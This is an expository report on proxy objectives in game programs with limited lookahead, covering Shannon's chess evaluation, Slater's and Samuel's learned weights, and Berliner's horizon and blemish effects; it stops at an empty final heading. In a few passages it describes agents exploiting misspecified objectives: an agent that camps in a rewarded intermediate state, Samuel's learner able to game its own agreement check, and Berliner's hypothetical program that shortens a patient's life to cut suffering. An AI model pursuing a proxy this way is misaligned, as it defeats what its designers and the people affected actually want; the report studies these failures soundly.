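# Proxy objectives for agents with limited lookahead

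## What a proxy objective is and why limited lookahead calls for one

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that an agent optimises in place of its true objective, which is what the agent or its designer ultimately wants. Agents, human or machine, use proxies when they must act before they can work out how their actions will affect the true objective. Chess is the standard example, partly because the rules clearly define the true objective, winning. But the win may be fifty moves away, so a player needs some other way to choose the next move. Chess players have counted pieces for this purpose since at least the eighteenth century, and in 1949 Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories turned the practice into a procedure that a computer could follow.

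A chess player in the middle of a game can work out the next two or three moves fairly reliably, and a line of checks and captures somewhat further, because these leave the opponent few replies. Past that she is guessing. Strong players have similar limits. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, cites an experiment in which Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. One master looked at sixteen variations and 44 positions, and his longest line ran to nine plies (a ply is one move by one player). Such a line usually ends before checkmate, so the master has to judge the final position by considering, for example, who has more pieces and whose king is safer.

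### Exact value

A chess player with unlimited time would not have to rely on judgment. Chess has no randomness or hidden information, and every game ends, so every position is one of three kinds: White can force a win (+1), Black can force a win (−1), or each side can force at least a draw (0). This number is the position's optimal value, V*, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there on.

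Finding V* is simple in principle. One starts from finished games and works back:

- if the game is over, V* is its result;
- if White is to move, V* is the highest V* among the positions White can move to;
- if Black is to move, V* is the lowest V* among the positions Black can move to.

This is minimax. Helmert (2026), in *Board Games*, a lecture at the University of Basel, states that it guarantees White at least V* however Black plays, and exactly V* if Black plays perfectly. Shannon remarks that two players who could do this would look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or offer a draw.

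The claim that every game ends needs a small correction. Shannon relied on the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but François Labelle points out in a comment in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, that a player has to claim that draw. Strictly speaking, chess became finite only in July 2014, when the draw became automatic after seventy-five such moves.

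In some games, a player can choose a winning move without working back from the end of the game. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. Otherwise, that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses. A player who knows this rule needs only one ply of lookahead and no proxy. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, and Shannon thought nobody ever would, because the rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

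The remaining step, working back from the end of the game, is infeasible because there are too many variations to examine. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10^3 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which gives (10^3)^40, or 10^120, variations. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 10^106 years. Helmert assumes 35 legal moves and fifty moves a side and gets 10^154 variations, but either total is far too large to search.

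Shortcuts reduce the work of solving chess, but not enough to make it feasible. A proof that White wins needs only one good move for White in each position, but it must still cover every reply by Black. With about 30 replies each time, that leaves 30^40 lines over 40 pairs of moves, or about 10^59. Storing the right move for every possible position would take fewer entries, because many different games pass through the same position, but Shannon estimated that there would still be about 10^43.

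### Searching to a fixed depth

So the program stops early. It follows every line to a set number of plies, the lookahead depth, and the positions where it stops are the leaves of the search. To each leaf it applies an evaluation function, a rule that turns features of the position into a score. Shannon's adds up the pieces, at 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total, and makes smaller corrections for pawn structure and mobility. From the leaves upward everything works as before. The score of a position with *d* plies of search left is:

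- the result, if the game is over (on a scale large enough to outweigh any other score);
- the evaluation function's score, if *d* = 0;
- otherwise the highest score with *d* − 1 plies left among White's moves, or the lowest among Black's.

In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores Black can reach by replying to these moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and expects a score of +1.

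A slightly larger tree, invented for this report, shows how much search depth matters. Each side has only two moves to choose from at every turn. Material is level, and White's queen guards the back rank but can leave to take a pawn. Scores are in pawns from White's point of view, and checkmate of White scores −200, using Shannon's weight for a king.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Score after two plies | White's second move | Scores after Black's two possible replies | Lower of the two |
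|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Knight retreats | +1 | a | +1, +2 | +1 |
| | | | b | 0, +1 | 0 |
| Take the pawn | Rook to the open file | +1 | c | +1, −200 | −200 |
| | | | d | +2, −200 | −200 |
| Leave it | Defends the pawn | 0 | e | 0, +1 | 0 |
| | | | f | −1, 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | Advances the pawn | 0 | g | 0, 0 | 0 |
| | | | h | −3, 0 | −3 |

A two-ply search stops at the third column. Both of Black's replies score +1 if White takes the pawn and 0 if White leaves it, so the program takes the pawn.

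A four-ply search uses the scores in the last column. If White takes the pawn and Black's knight retreats, White picks the better of +1 and 0, which is +1. If White takes and Black's rook comes to the open file, both of White's moves allow mate on the back rank and score −200. Black will choose the rook move, so taking the pawn scores −200 at this depth. Leaving the pawn still scores 0, because White's second move can hold the balance after each of Black's replies, so the program leaves it alone.

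The count at two plies correctly showed White a pawn ahead. But that was the wrong moment to count, and only searching two plies deeper revealed this.

Searching more plies takes much more computation, though. With 30 moves in each position, a four-ply search has about 800,000 leaves. Shannon estimates that searching three moves a side requires about 10^9 evaluations. At a microsecond each, which he calls "very optimistic", that takes more than sixteen minutes for one move. If the search is exhaustive, a machine a thousand times faster can search only one move further for each side. Some decisive events will lie beyond whatever depth a machine can reach.

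### When every leaf scores the same

Piece count is only a proxy for what the player wants, which is to win. The leaves could instead be scored by the true objective, which *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) expresses for chess as a reward function, meaning the numbers, step by step, whose sum an agent tries to maximise. Leaving draws aside, a winning state earns 1, a losing state −1, and every other board state 0. This reward function states exactly what the player wants, but it is almost useless as a guide for a program that looks only a few plies ahead.

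The web page *Statistics on chess games* gives exact counts of the possible chess games from the starting position. After three plies there are 8,902, and none has ended in checkmate. After four plies 8 of 197,281 have, and after five, 347 of 4,865,609. After ten plies there are about 69 trillion possible games, and some 8.8 billion of them end in checkmate on the tenth ply. All these mates happen only because the losing side chooses moves that allow them. According to the page's table of forced mates, none of White's twenty first moves lets either side force mate within those ten plies. A program that searched all 69 trillion games and scored only finished ones would therefore score every first move 0.

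It would then have twenty tied moves and no basis for choosing among them, so it might as well pick one at random. Shannon tried a player that picks legal moves at random. He usually checkmated it in four or five moves, and he put its chance of beating the grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik at about 10^−75. The ten-ply program would do better, because it would avoid every forced mate within ten plies and play any that it found. But in quiet positions, which make up most of a game, it would play like the random player.

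Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that hunts worms on a grid of nine squares with walls between the rows. The bird earns reward only when it eats. In the worst case, it must plan eight steps ahead to reach a worm. If it plans fewer steps ahead, there are squares from which none of its possible plans includes a meal. All its actions then have the same value, and it chooses among them at random. The true objective is fully specified, but at those squares it gives the bird no reason to choose one action over another.

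A proxy objective gives different scores to positions that the true objective scores the same at the agent's lookahead depth. How much this helps depends on whether the positions with higher scores offer better prospects.

### The best program for a given machine

An agent that relies on a proxy objective falls short of perfect rationality, but Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argued in 1995 that this is the wrong standard. Perfect rationality, the classical standard, requires the action with the highest expected utility given everything the agent has observed. Choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time, so no agent meets this standard outside trivial environments. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* deals with bounded agents, whose computing time, memory or model of the world is too limited for optimal choice, and asks which program such an agent should run instead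 of which action it should take.

An agent function specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest expected utility of all agent functions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility of all the programs its machine can run. Both definitions use the same utility and environments, but the second has a smaller set of candidates.

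Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess to illustrate the difference between a program that would eventually find the right move and one that is bounded-optimal. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would pick the right move, but its clock would run out long before its first move, so it would lose every game. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, which allow 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected result in tournament play and is therefore bounded-optimal for the machine, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

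For simpler tasks, the best program can be identified. Suppose an agent has a fixed deadline and several decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality (the expected reward of the action it recommends). The best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. In one example, procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 need 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a six-second deadline, the five-second procedure is optimal. The seven-second procedure is worth nothing under that deadline, so the five-second one isn't an approximation to it.

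In this framework, the utility function belongs to the designer, who uses it to judge the program from outside, and the program need not represent it. The definition therefore allows that the best chess program for a small machine could spend its time maximising a proxy, such as a piece count. Sorg and colleagues raise a question that designers seldom ask, whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, and conjecture that for bounded agents the answer is often no.

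Bounded optimality sets a standard for programs but offers little help in finding one that meets it. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs for tasks about as complex as sorting mail. Nobody has proved that the best chess program for any real computer counts material. The argument for counting it is based on how well programs that do so play.

### An estimate or an aim

A score at a leaf can be either an estimate of how well the agent will end up doing by the true objective or a different goal that someone has substituted for it. The arithmetic of the search may look the same in both cases.

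Textbooks teach the score as an estimate. In the lecture *Board Games*, Helmert (2026) has the program treat a leaf as if the game had ended there, with an estimate in place of the result, and says that high scores should go with good winning chances. As Shannon noticed, winning chances differ slightly from V*. V* has only three values, and for a perfect player the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate next move. Between players who make mistakes, an extra queen wins easily but an extra pawn may not win at all, and a graded score can express that difference.

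An estimate fails when it predicts wrongly. In Shannon's example, White's queen captures Black's, and White is nine points ahead for one ply, until Black recaptures. A better formula or a longer search usually corrects the error.

A proxy can also fail by becoming an aim in itself. A chess player who has come to want material for its own sake will pass up checkmate to win a rook, leaving the mate for later, even though her predictions may all be accurate. Deeper search only makes her better at collecting pieces. Shannon's weight of 200 for the king guards against this in a small way, because it exceeds the combined weight of everything else on the board, so no amount of captured material can count for more than checkmate.

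*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how badly a mistaken objective can turn out. An agent starts in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. It then enters an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or go on to a goal state, which gives a large reward *M* and sends it back to the start. If the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 and *M* = 100, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, changes its reward from −1 to 5, a circuit earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average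 the environment allows.

The agent found the exact optimum over an unlimited future, but for the wrong reward, so short lookahead plays no part in this result. The example depends on a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely, and the theorem that Marklund and colleagues prove about it covers only this environment. Rewarding a means to an end does not always do such damage. A 1999 theorem identifies one way of adding an estimate to the reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

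Search depth also affects whether a bounded agent acts as if its proxy were an estimate or a goal. Shannon observes that his chess machine would readily sacrifice a queen if the combination that justified it ended within its computing limits. The search then reaches the result, which overrides the piece count, as it should if the count is only an estimate. If the mate lies one ply beyond those limits, the program keeps its queen, just as it would if its goal were to keep queens.

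The program also picks, out of thousands of positions, the ones where its proxy is highest. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version was about statistical patterns, which "will tend to collapse" when someone uses them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this version, then distinguishes several ways a measure can stop tracking its goal.

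## 1949–1967: Material and mobility in the first game programs

Written out, Shannon's evaluation function for chess is a single weighted sum:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. Mobility is m, which Shannon measured as the number of legal moves. The letters d, s and i count three kinds of weak pawn. *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950* (Hsu, 2025) defines them. A doubled pawn (d) is on the same file as another pawn of its own side. A backward pawn (s) has fallen behind its neighbour and cannot advance safely. An isolated pawn (i) has no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

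Under these weights, one pawn counts as much as ten legal moves or two pawn weaknesses. If White's extra pawn is both doubled and isolated, it gains 1 point for material and loses 0.5 for each weakness, so it adds nothing to White's score.

Chess players already knew the piece values, but Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 "merely the writer's rough estimate". He also described the whole function as approximate because it rests on maxims such as "doubled pawns are weak", which generalise from many games, and he thought a player could probably find counterexamples to any of them. The function also leaves out many features, some of which he listed in an appendix. He wanted it to include advantages likely to outlast the lines that the program searches, and he left forks and discovered checks to the search. What belongs in the proxy therefore depends partly on the lookahead depth.

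Several of the features in the appendix overlap. A rook on an open file, which has no pawns on it, usually has more legal moves than a rook stuck behind its own pawn. A program that gives points for both open files and mobility therefore counts part of the advantage twice. Shannon presented the advice about open files as part of a more general principle about mobility, but he offered no correction for the double counting. He said only that the weights should come from "some experimental procedure".

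### Slater's statistics from master games

Eliot Slater, a British psychiatrist, tried to measure some of these values in the same year. For *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (Slater, 1950), he collected master games played between 1914 and the 1930s and looked at the position in each game after twenty moves. He defined the value of a kind of position as White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games. A value of +1 means White always won, and 0 means the two sides won equally often.

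The value was +0.27 when White was a pawn ahead at move 20 and −0.21 when Black was. A value of +0.27 means that White won 27 more games than Black per hundred, or about 64 per cent of the points if a draw counts half. Averaging the two values without their signs makes a pawn worth about 0.24.

Slater called gains in material "highly decisive", but they came too slowly to guide most moves. By move 20, one player had won material in only 98 of 350 games. In the other 252, a program that only counted pieces would have scored the position as level. Slater wanted a measure that changes in smaller steps, and proposed mobility.

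His first evidence came from 78 games that someone won by move 40. On average both players' legal moves increased as the pieces came out and decreased as they came off the board, and the winners had a lead that kept growing. That is weak evidence by itself, because a player who is winning usually has more pieces left to move. Slater's second test avoids this problem. He took 380 games that reached move 20 with material level and compared the results with the mobility difference M. His printed formula for M is White's legal moves minus Black's, but he gives its limits as +1 and −1, so he presumably divided by the total. The points lay close to a straight line:

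f = 0.086 + 1.658M

With equal mobility, White's value is 0.086, presumably the benefit of moving first. If White has 36 legal moves and Black 30, M is 6/66, or 0.09, and the value rises to 0.24. The line can hold only for moderate differences, because it passes the maximum value of +1 when M is about 0.55.

The line also gives a rough check on Shannon's guess that a ten-move advantage in mobility is worth a pawn. To gain 0.24, the value of a pawn, a player needs M to rise by about 0.145. When the two sides have some 60 to 66 legal moves between them, that rise equals a difference of nine or ten moves.

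Slater then asked how well these measures predict the result of a single game. He expressed the error in points per hundred games, scoring a Black win as −1, a draw as 0 and a White win as 1. Random guessing gives an error of 89. If the three results are equally common, there are nine equally likely pairs of guess and result. Three pairs match, four differ by one point and two differ by two, so the average error is 8/9 of a point per game. Ranking the games by mobility reduced the error to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55.

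Slater called this efficiency "rather low", and doubted that anyone could improve it much without using subjective judgment. Part of the error comes from players losing drawn positions and failing to win won ones. He estimated the error from such lapses at 40 points per hundred, based on annotations by Alexander Alekhine, a world champion. So even someone who knew V* at move 20 would often predict the wrong result.

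### Counting one advantage twice

Slater also measured control of space, which he defined as the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player can deny the opponent for at least one move. It correlated with mobility at +0.83, and he concluded that the two concepts were "nearly identical". He thought that much of what players call development or initiative was mobility too, and that a single mobility term might replace several of Shannon's features. The definition of mobility may matter little. Hartmann later compared counts of legal moves with counts of attacked squares in 60,177 positions from grandmaster games and found that they all correlated highly (*The Notion of Mobility, and the Work of De Groot and Slater*).

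Overlap of this kind causes trouble when someone measures the value of each feature separately and adds the results. Suppose that mobility and space, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have the same correlation *r* with the result of the game. Slater did not report this for space, but equal correlations keep the arithmetic simple. Fitted alone, each feature gets the weight *r*. Part of that weight is borrowed, though, because positions with more mobility usually have more space as well. If both features are in the formula and each has the weight *b*, then

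b + 0.83b = r, so b = r/1.83.

Adding the separately fitted weights therefore overstates the joint effect by a factor of 1.83. If *r* is 0.4, a position one standard deviation above average on both features should score about 0.44, but the program gives it 0.80. Mobility alone explains 16 per cent of the variance in results, and adding the second feature raises this to only 17.5 per cent.

The error affects play because the program weighs these features against material. If every weight were inflated by the same factor, the program would still rank the moves in the same order. Suppose instead that the weight on a pawn is right, and that a move improves mobility and space by a combined 0.6 of a pawn. The program scores the improvement at 1.1 pawns, so it will give up a pawn to get it. It will make this bad trade whenever the combined gain is worth between 0.55 and 1 pawn. Adding more correlated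 features increases the overstatement, which reaches a factor of 4.32 with five features that all correlate at 0.83 with one another.

Slater avoided double counting by keeping mobility and dropping the features that nearly duplicated it. Fitting all the weights together, as later programmers did, also removes the double counting. Both remedies depend on the assumption that features which predict results in master games will still predict them when a program deliberately maximises those features.

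### Does mobility win games?

In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program for the MANIAC I computer that played chess without bishops on a 36-square board. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program searched four plies in about twelve minutes and scored positions by material and mobility. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess*, two of the group, Paul Stein and Stanislaw Ulam, regarded material and mobility as the fundamental principles of good play.

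Slater's correlation is good evidence that mobility accompanies winning, but the link has several possible explanations. Mobility may help directly, since a player with more options is more likely to have a good one. Or stronger players may both win more often and place their pieces better, which would make their mobility mostly a sign of skill. Slater's 380 games rule out a material advantage as the common cause, but he did not account for the players' strength. M predicts results equally well under either explanation, but if mobility is mainly a sign of skill, a weak program gains little by choosing moves that increase it.

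Slater's main example is a series of checks, which he says is dangerous because each check leaves the opponent very few legal moves. With Shannon's weights, a check that cuts Black's moves from 30 to 3 raises White's score by 2.7, nearly the value of a knight. Often Black just moves the king and has all the other moves back a turn later. Masters tend to give check when it achieves something, so in their games low mobility after a check may well go with real danger. A program that stops its search at the check gets the higher score whether or not the check achieves anything. Shannon wanted programs to follow such forcing lines until the position settled down, which would remove most of this false gain.

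Mobility can also mislead in positions without checks. Suppose both players open by moving the king's pawn two squares. If White then moves the queen to h5, a common beginner's move, White has 39 possible moves (counted as if it were White's turn again) and Black has 26. If White instead moves the king's knight to f3, the usual master move, White has 27 and Black has 29. Slater's line gives the queen move a value of 0.42 and the knight move 0.03, a difference of more than a pawn and a half. But Black can bring out pieces while attacking the queen, and White then loses time moving it again.

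Slater meant his line to be used differently. He fitted it to positions at move 20, and he recommended maximising mobility over a series of moves, after dealing with immediate tactics. Still, the example shows why master games are an incomplete guide. Masters seldom expose their queen to gain mobility, so their games contain few cases where high mobility goes with a bad position. A program that maximises mobility will search for those cases. Slater also speculated that an advantage in mobility might be decisive in many contests "from draughts to war", an idea that researchers much later developed into general measures of control.

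### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by Arthur Samuel of IBM, describes a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its own evaluation function as it played. A checkers player who cannot move loses, so the true objective is to reduce the opponent's mobility to zero. Samuel nevertheless made the number of pieces the main term and ranked positional terms below it. He reasoned that a program that cannot search to the end of the game should look for a gain in pieces or, if it cannot find one, for a positional advantage that may lead to one.

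Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term himself and did not let his checkers program change it. He pointed out that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away.

For the rest, Samuel supplied 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. Many of them overlapped. One was total mobility, the number of squares a side could move to. Another was the number of those squares where the opponent could capture the piece without an exchange. "Undenied mobility" was the first number minus the second, so any two of these terms determined the third. Samuel also entered one term twice under different names, to test how much the chance timing of a term's entry into the formula mattered. He would have liked a set of terms that did not overlap, but thought that nobody knew enough about checkers to define one.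 He settled for a long list and hoped that it covered everything important, "even though in an involved and redundant way".

To learn, the program compared two scores after each move, the one it had given the position a turn earlier, before any search, and the one that a search now returned. If the new score was higher, the program had undervalued the position. For each term, it kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of the difference between the scores, and it gave larger weights to terms with higher correlations. The term with the lowest correlation received a mark. A term with enough marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it.

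In a footnote, Samuel admits a flaw in this scheme. The program adjusted its scoring to make early scores agree with later ones, and it could have done this perfectly by keeping only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Those scores would have been useless for choosing a move. The fixed piece term prevented this because pieces come off the board during a game.

The first version was erratic, but after 28 games it was approaching what players called better-than-average checkers. Samuel then made the learning more cautious and ran a second series. After 42 games in that series, the program had discarded undenied mobility as a separate term, despite having adjusted it 707 times. Yet four of the five terms with the highest correlations were combinations involving mobility, and the top one paired it with control of the centre.

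Samuel combined features in pairs by splitting the range of each feature in two, for instance into "ahead" and "not ahead", and making a separate term for each of the four possible combinations. These terms let the program value mobility differently depending on what else was on the board. But covering every pair of his 27 simple features would have taken 1,404 terms, and some effects depend on more than two features.

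### Signature tables

A weighted sum gives a feature the same value regardless of the rest of the position. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel counted this assumption among his checkers program's most glaring defects.

Samuel was now training the program on some 250,000 positions from master games. For each feature, he counted the alternative moves that scored lower on it than the master's move (L) and those that scored higher (H), then used (L − H)/(L + H) as the feature's weight. This method calculates each weight without regard to the other features, so it overstates features that overlap. Samuel saw signs that many weak features could together outweigh a good one. Using 15 features, the program drew five games and lost one against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion. An analyst picked out its six worst moves, and Samuel had the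 program choose again in those positions. With 20 features it did no better, but with only 10 it improved clearly in two of the six. He cautioned that the shorter formula might have made mistakes in other positions.

Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, suggested replacing the sum with what Samuel called signature tables. In an early version, the program recorded each feature only as +1, 0 or −1, depending on which side was ahead on it, and put related features into groups of five. Five features with three possible values each give 3^5, or 243, combinations, and the table had an entry for each. The program looked up the position's combination in the table and used the value learned for that combination as a whole.

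Suppose two overlapping features are each worth 0.30 alone, and the pair is worth 0.35. A sum with weights of 0.30 and 0.30 gives the pair 0.60. Lowering the weights to correct this undervalues each feature when it appears alone. A table can store all three values because it has a separate entry for each combination.

A single table for 27 three-valued features would be too large, with 3^27 entries, or about 7.6 trillion. As a compromise, Samuel used a hierarchy of tables. He put 27 features, some of them now with five or seven possible values, into nine groups of three, with a table for each group. The outputs of these nine tables were the inputs to three more, and the outputs of those three were the inputs to a final table that gave the score. He kept a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game. The hierarchy captures interactions within a group in detail but interactions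 between groups only coarsely, so it matters how the features are grouped, and Samuel could not settle how to do this. Putting related features together lets the table allow for their overlap, but if two features measure exactly the same thing, the second wastes a place in the group.

He compared the methods by how they ranked the master's move against the alternatives, with almost no search:

| Master moves studied | Signature tables | Weighted sum |
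|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 5,446 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 173,091 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The score is again (L − H)/(L + H), where L is now the number of alternatives that the program rated below the master's move and H is the number it rated as high or higher. A score of 0.48 means that the program rated 74 per cent of the alternatives below the master's move, and 0.26 means 63 per cent. The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables kept improving for much longer.

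Samuel concluded that the tables were superior, and the gap between his two programs is large. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from capturing interactions, because the weighted sum used weights taken from each feature separately, and jointly fitted weights might have narrowed it. The comparison also measures agreement with masters, which is itself a proxy for winning.

Samuel noticed another problem with learning from masters. After the program had studied 100,000 positions, some combinations in the tables had still never occurred. The search often had to rely on entries with little or no data, because it examined a huge number of positions that no master would allow. Until a good deal of learning had filled the tables, play was somewhat erratic unless Samuel estimated the missing values from neighbouring ones.

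In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), a draft epilogue to the two papers, Samuel wrote that his hopes for the tables "were never realized". Even players well below master level discovered limitations in the program and learned to steer the game into positions where it played very badly. Samuel could not see how to fix this at the time, and with other work pressing, he gave up the project.

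## From 1973: The horizon effect and cases where deeper search chooses worse

Chess programs hardly improved between 1968 and 1973. The best of them searched about five plies, scored the leaves much as Shannon had proposed, and played slightly worse than the median tournament player. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion then at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the programs' design. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he described what he named the horizon effect, an error that a program makes because a decisive event lies just beyond its lookahead depth. He showed that a program will miss such an event and will also give up material to delay it beyond that depth.

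### A bishop that White cannot save

Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through a position in which White is about to lose a bishop. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks the bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black's c-pawn advances to c4 and traps it. White can take that pawn before Black recaptures, so White loses a bishop for a pawn, a net loss of 2 points on Shannon's scale.

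Suppose the program searches three plies, then follows any captures to their end before it counts the pieces. It compares these lines:

| Line | What the program finds when the line stops | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bb3 c4 2. Bxc4 | Black recaptures the bishop | −2 |
| 1. e5 bxa4 2. exf6 | White has a knight in return for the bishop | about 0 |
| 1. e5 dxe5 2. Bb3 | White is a pawn down, and no capture wins the bishop | −1 |

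The move 1. e5 attacks a black knight. Black's better reply is to take the pawn, which scores −1. Because −1 is better for White than −2, the program plays 1. e5 and loses a pawn. Black's c-pawn can still advance and trap the bishop, but that move now comes on the fourth ply, one ply beyond the search depth.

On the program's next turn, its search reaches the advance again, so it tries to find another delaying move. White's rook can take a bishop on d7, a knight recaptures, and White's own bishop retreats to b3, where the search stops. Giving up a rook for a bishop loses 2 points, the same as losing the bishop for a pawn, so on these values the smaller terms of the evaluation function would decide between them. Berliner had no doubt that a program of the time would give up the rook. Black then traps the bishop anyway, and White has lost 5 points instead of 2. Berliner had seen programs continue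 like this for five or six moves, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

The program always counts the pieces correctly. Its mistake is to compare a line whose score already includes the loss of the bishop with a line whose score does not yet include it. It chooses the second line because the loss is missing from that score.

### Quiescence search

The program in this example already uses the standard remedy, quiescence search, which continues searching from a leaf until the position is quiet. The player to move at a leaf can either accept the evaluation function's score or try a capture. After a capture, the opponent has the same choice. The search ends when neither player can gain by capturing.

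This corrects the error in Shannon's example of the queen exchange, because Black will recapture instead of accepting a score that leaves White a queen ahead. Shannon had wanted a similar method, and by the 1970s it was common practice.

A quiescence search that considers only captures cannot save White's material in Berliner's position, because the pawn advance that traps the bishop is not a capture. Berliner attributed this to programs now having two searches with different rules about which moves to examine. If a program can delay a threat until only the quiescence search could find it, and that search ignores moves of that type, the score does not reflect the threat. Adding quiet threats to the quiescence search would fix this, but there are very many quiet moves, and the search is practical only because it leaves most of them out.

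Richard Greenblatt, whose 1967 program was the first to attract wide attention, tried a repair that required less computation. His program searched each new best line two plies further before accepting it. This is enough to expose 1. e5, but the search can still miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out.

Programs also made the opposite mistake and took advantages too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White would like a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once with a pawn. A five-ply search has White exchange pawns and rooks first, which uses up four plies, and then move the knight to e5 on the fifth. The search stops there, before Black's pawn move, and gives White credit for a well-placed knight. Berliner called this the positive horizon effect. In a different position, a three-ply search immediately pushes a White pawn that is close to promotion, because White then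 wins at least a knight for it. Two quiet bishop moves first would have forced the pawn through to become a queen, but that gain is beyond the search's depth.

Opponents could exploit the horizon effect. In 1983 Friedel tested commercial chess computers on a position in which White's king could capture a knight in the corner but would then lose to Black's advancing pawns. Playing White, he moved the king away from the knight instead. The computer saw that its winning move would now let the king come back and take the knight, so it gave up a pawn to postpone the capture. Three moves later it had given up a second pawn, and the game was a draw. Without the king's retreat, the computer would have seen that the knight was lost whatever it did, and would have gone on to win.

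Faster machines can now solve positions like these. Friedel could not recreate the old errors for his readers in 2020, because in another of his test positions even a browser-based chess engine found the win with a thousandth of a second per move. The general problem lasted longer, and in 1992 Tony Marsland still called it "an unresolved defect of chess programs" (quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki).

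Berliner wanted to replace the fixed depth with a search that examined few moves, followed them as far as necessary and applied the same rules throughout. His program CAPS-II regularly reached ten plies, twice the usual depth, and solved some tactical problems that other programs of the time could not, but it did not play complete games well. He had also argued, wrongly, that nobody could extend the existing design to master strength. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) lists hardware that allowed deeper minimax searches among the key reasons for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

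### Jumps in the evaluation function

Berliner found a related fault in BKG, his backgammon program, which searched very little because the dice create so many possible continuations. *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG* (1977) reports that he divided positions into classes and gave each class its own evaluation function. Play improved, but the program had trouble at the boundaries between classes. In *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, Berliner (1979) explained that a program will cross a sudden step in its evaluation function too soon if the score is higher on the other side, and will put off crossing if the score is lower. He called this the blemish effect.

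Berliner's example is a chess program that scores a king well in the corner for most of the game and in the centre during the endgame, which begins when the pieces left on the board fall below some total. Suppose the corner adds half a pawn to the score before this threshold and subtracts half a pawn after it. An even exchange of pieces that crosses the threshold then lowers the score by a whole pawn, although the king's safety has barely changed. The program will accept any smaller loss to avoid the exchange. If the value of the corner instead falls in ten equal steps as pieces leave the board, the same exchange lowers the score by only a tenth of a pawn. Berliner's remedy is to make the evaluation function smooth, so that no single move changes the score much unless it changes the position much.

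The horizon effect depends on where the search stops, while the blemish effect depends on the shape of the proxy. In both, the program has some control over a quantity that the designer assumed would only describe the position. Berliner gave another example of this problem, in which a program is told to minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain multiplied by its duration. If the pain is severe and hard to relieve, the program can reduce the product by shortening the patient's life, even if another term in the formula puts a high value on staying alive. Berliner called this a suicide construction. His solution was to fix the duration at its value in the original situation, so that the program could gain nothing by changing it.

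BKG became much stronger after the changes. The old version had solved 45 per cent of the backgammon textbook problems it could attempt, and the new one solved 66 per cent of the full set. In games between them, the new version took 64 per cent of the points. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to smoothness, because Berliner also spent eight more months on the program and added new knowledge to it.

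He suspected that the blemish effect had also hurt Samuel's checkers program, because every boundary between two values of a feature in the signature tables was a step that the program could exploit. If he was right, this would help explain why the program sometimes played so badly.

### More search, worse decisions

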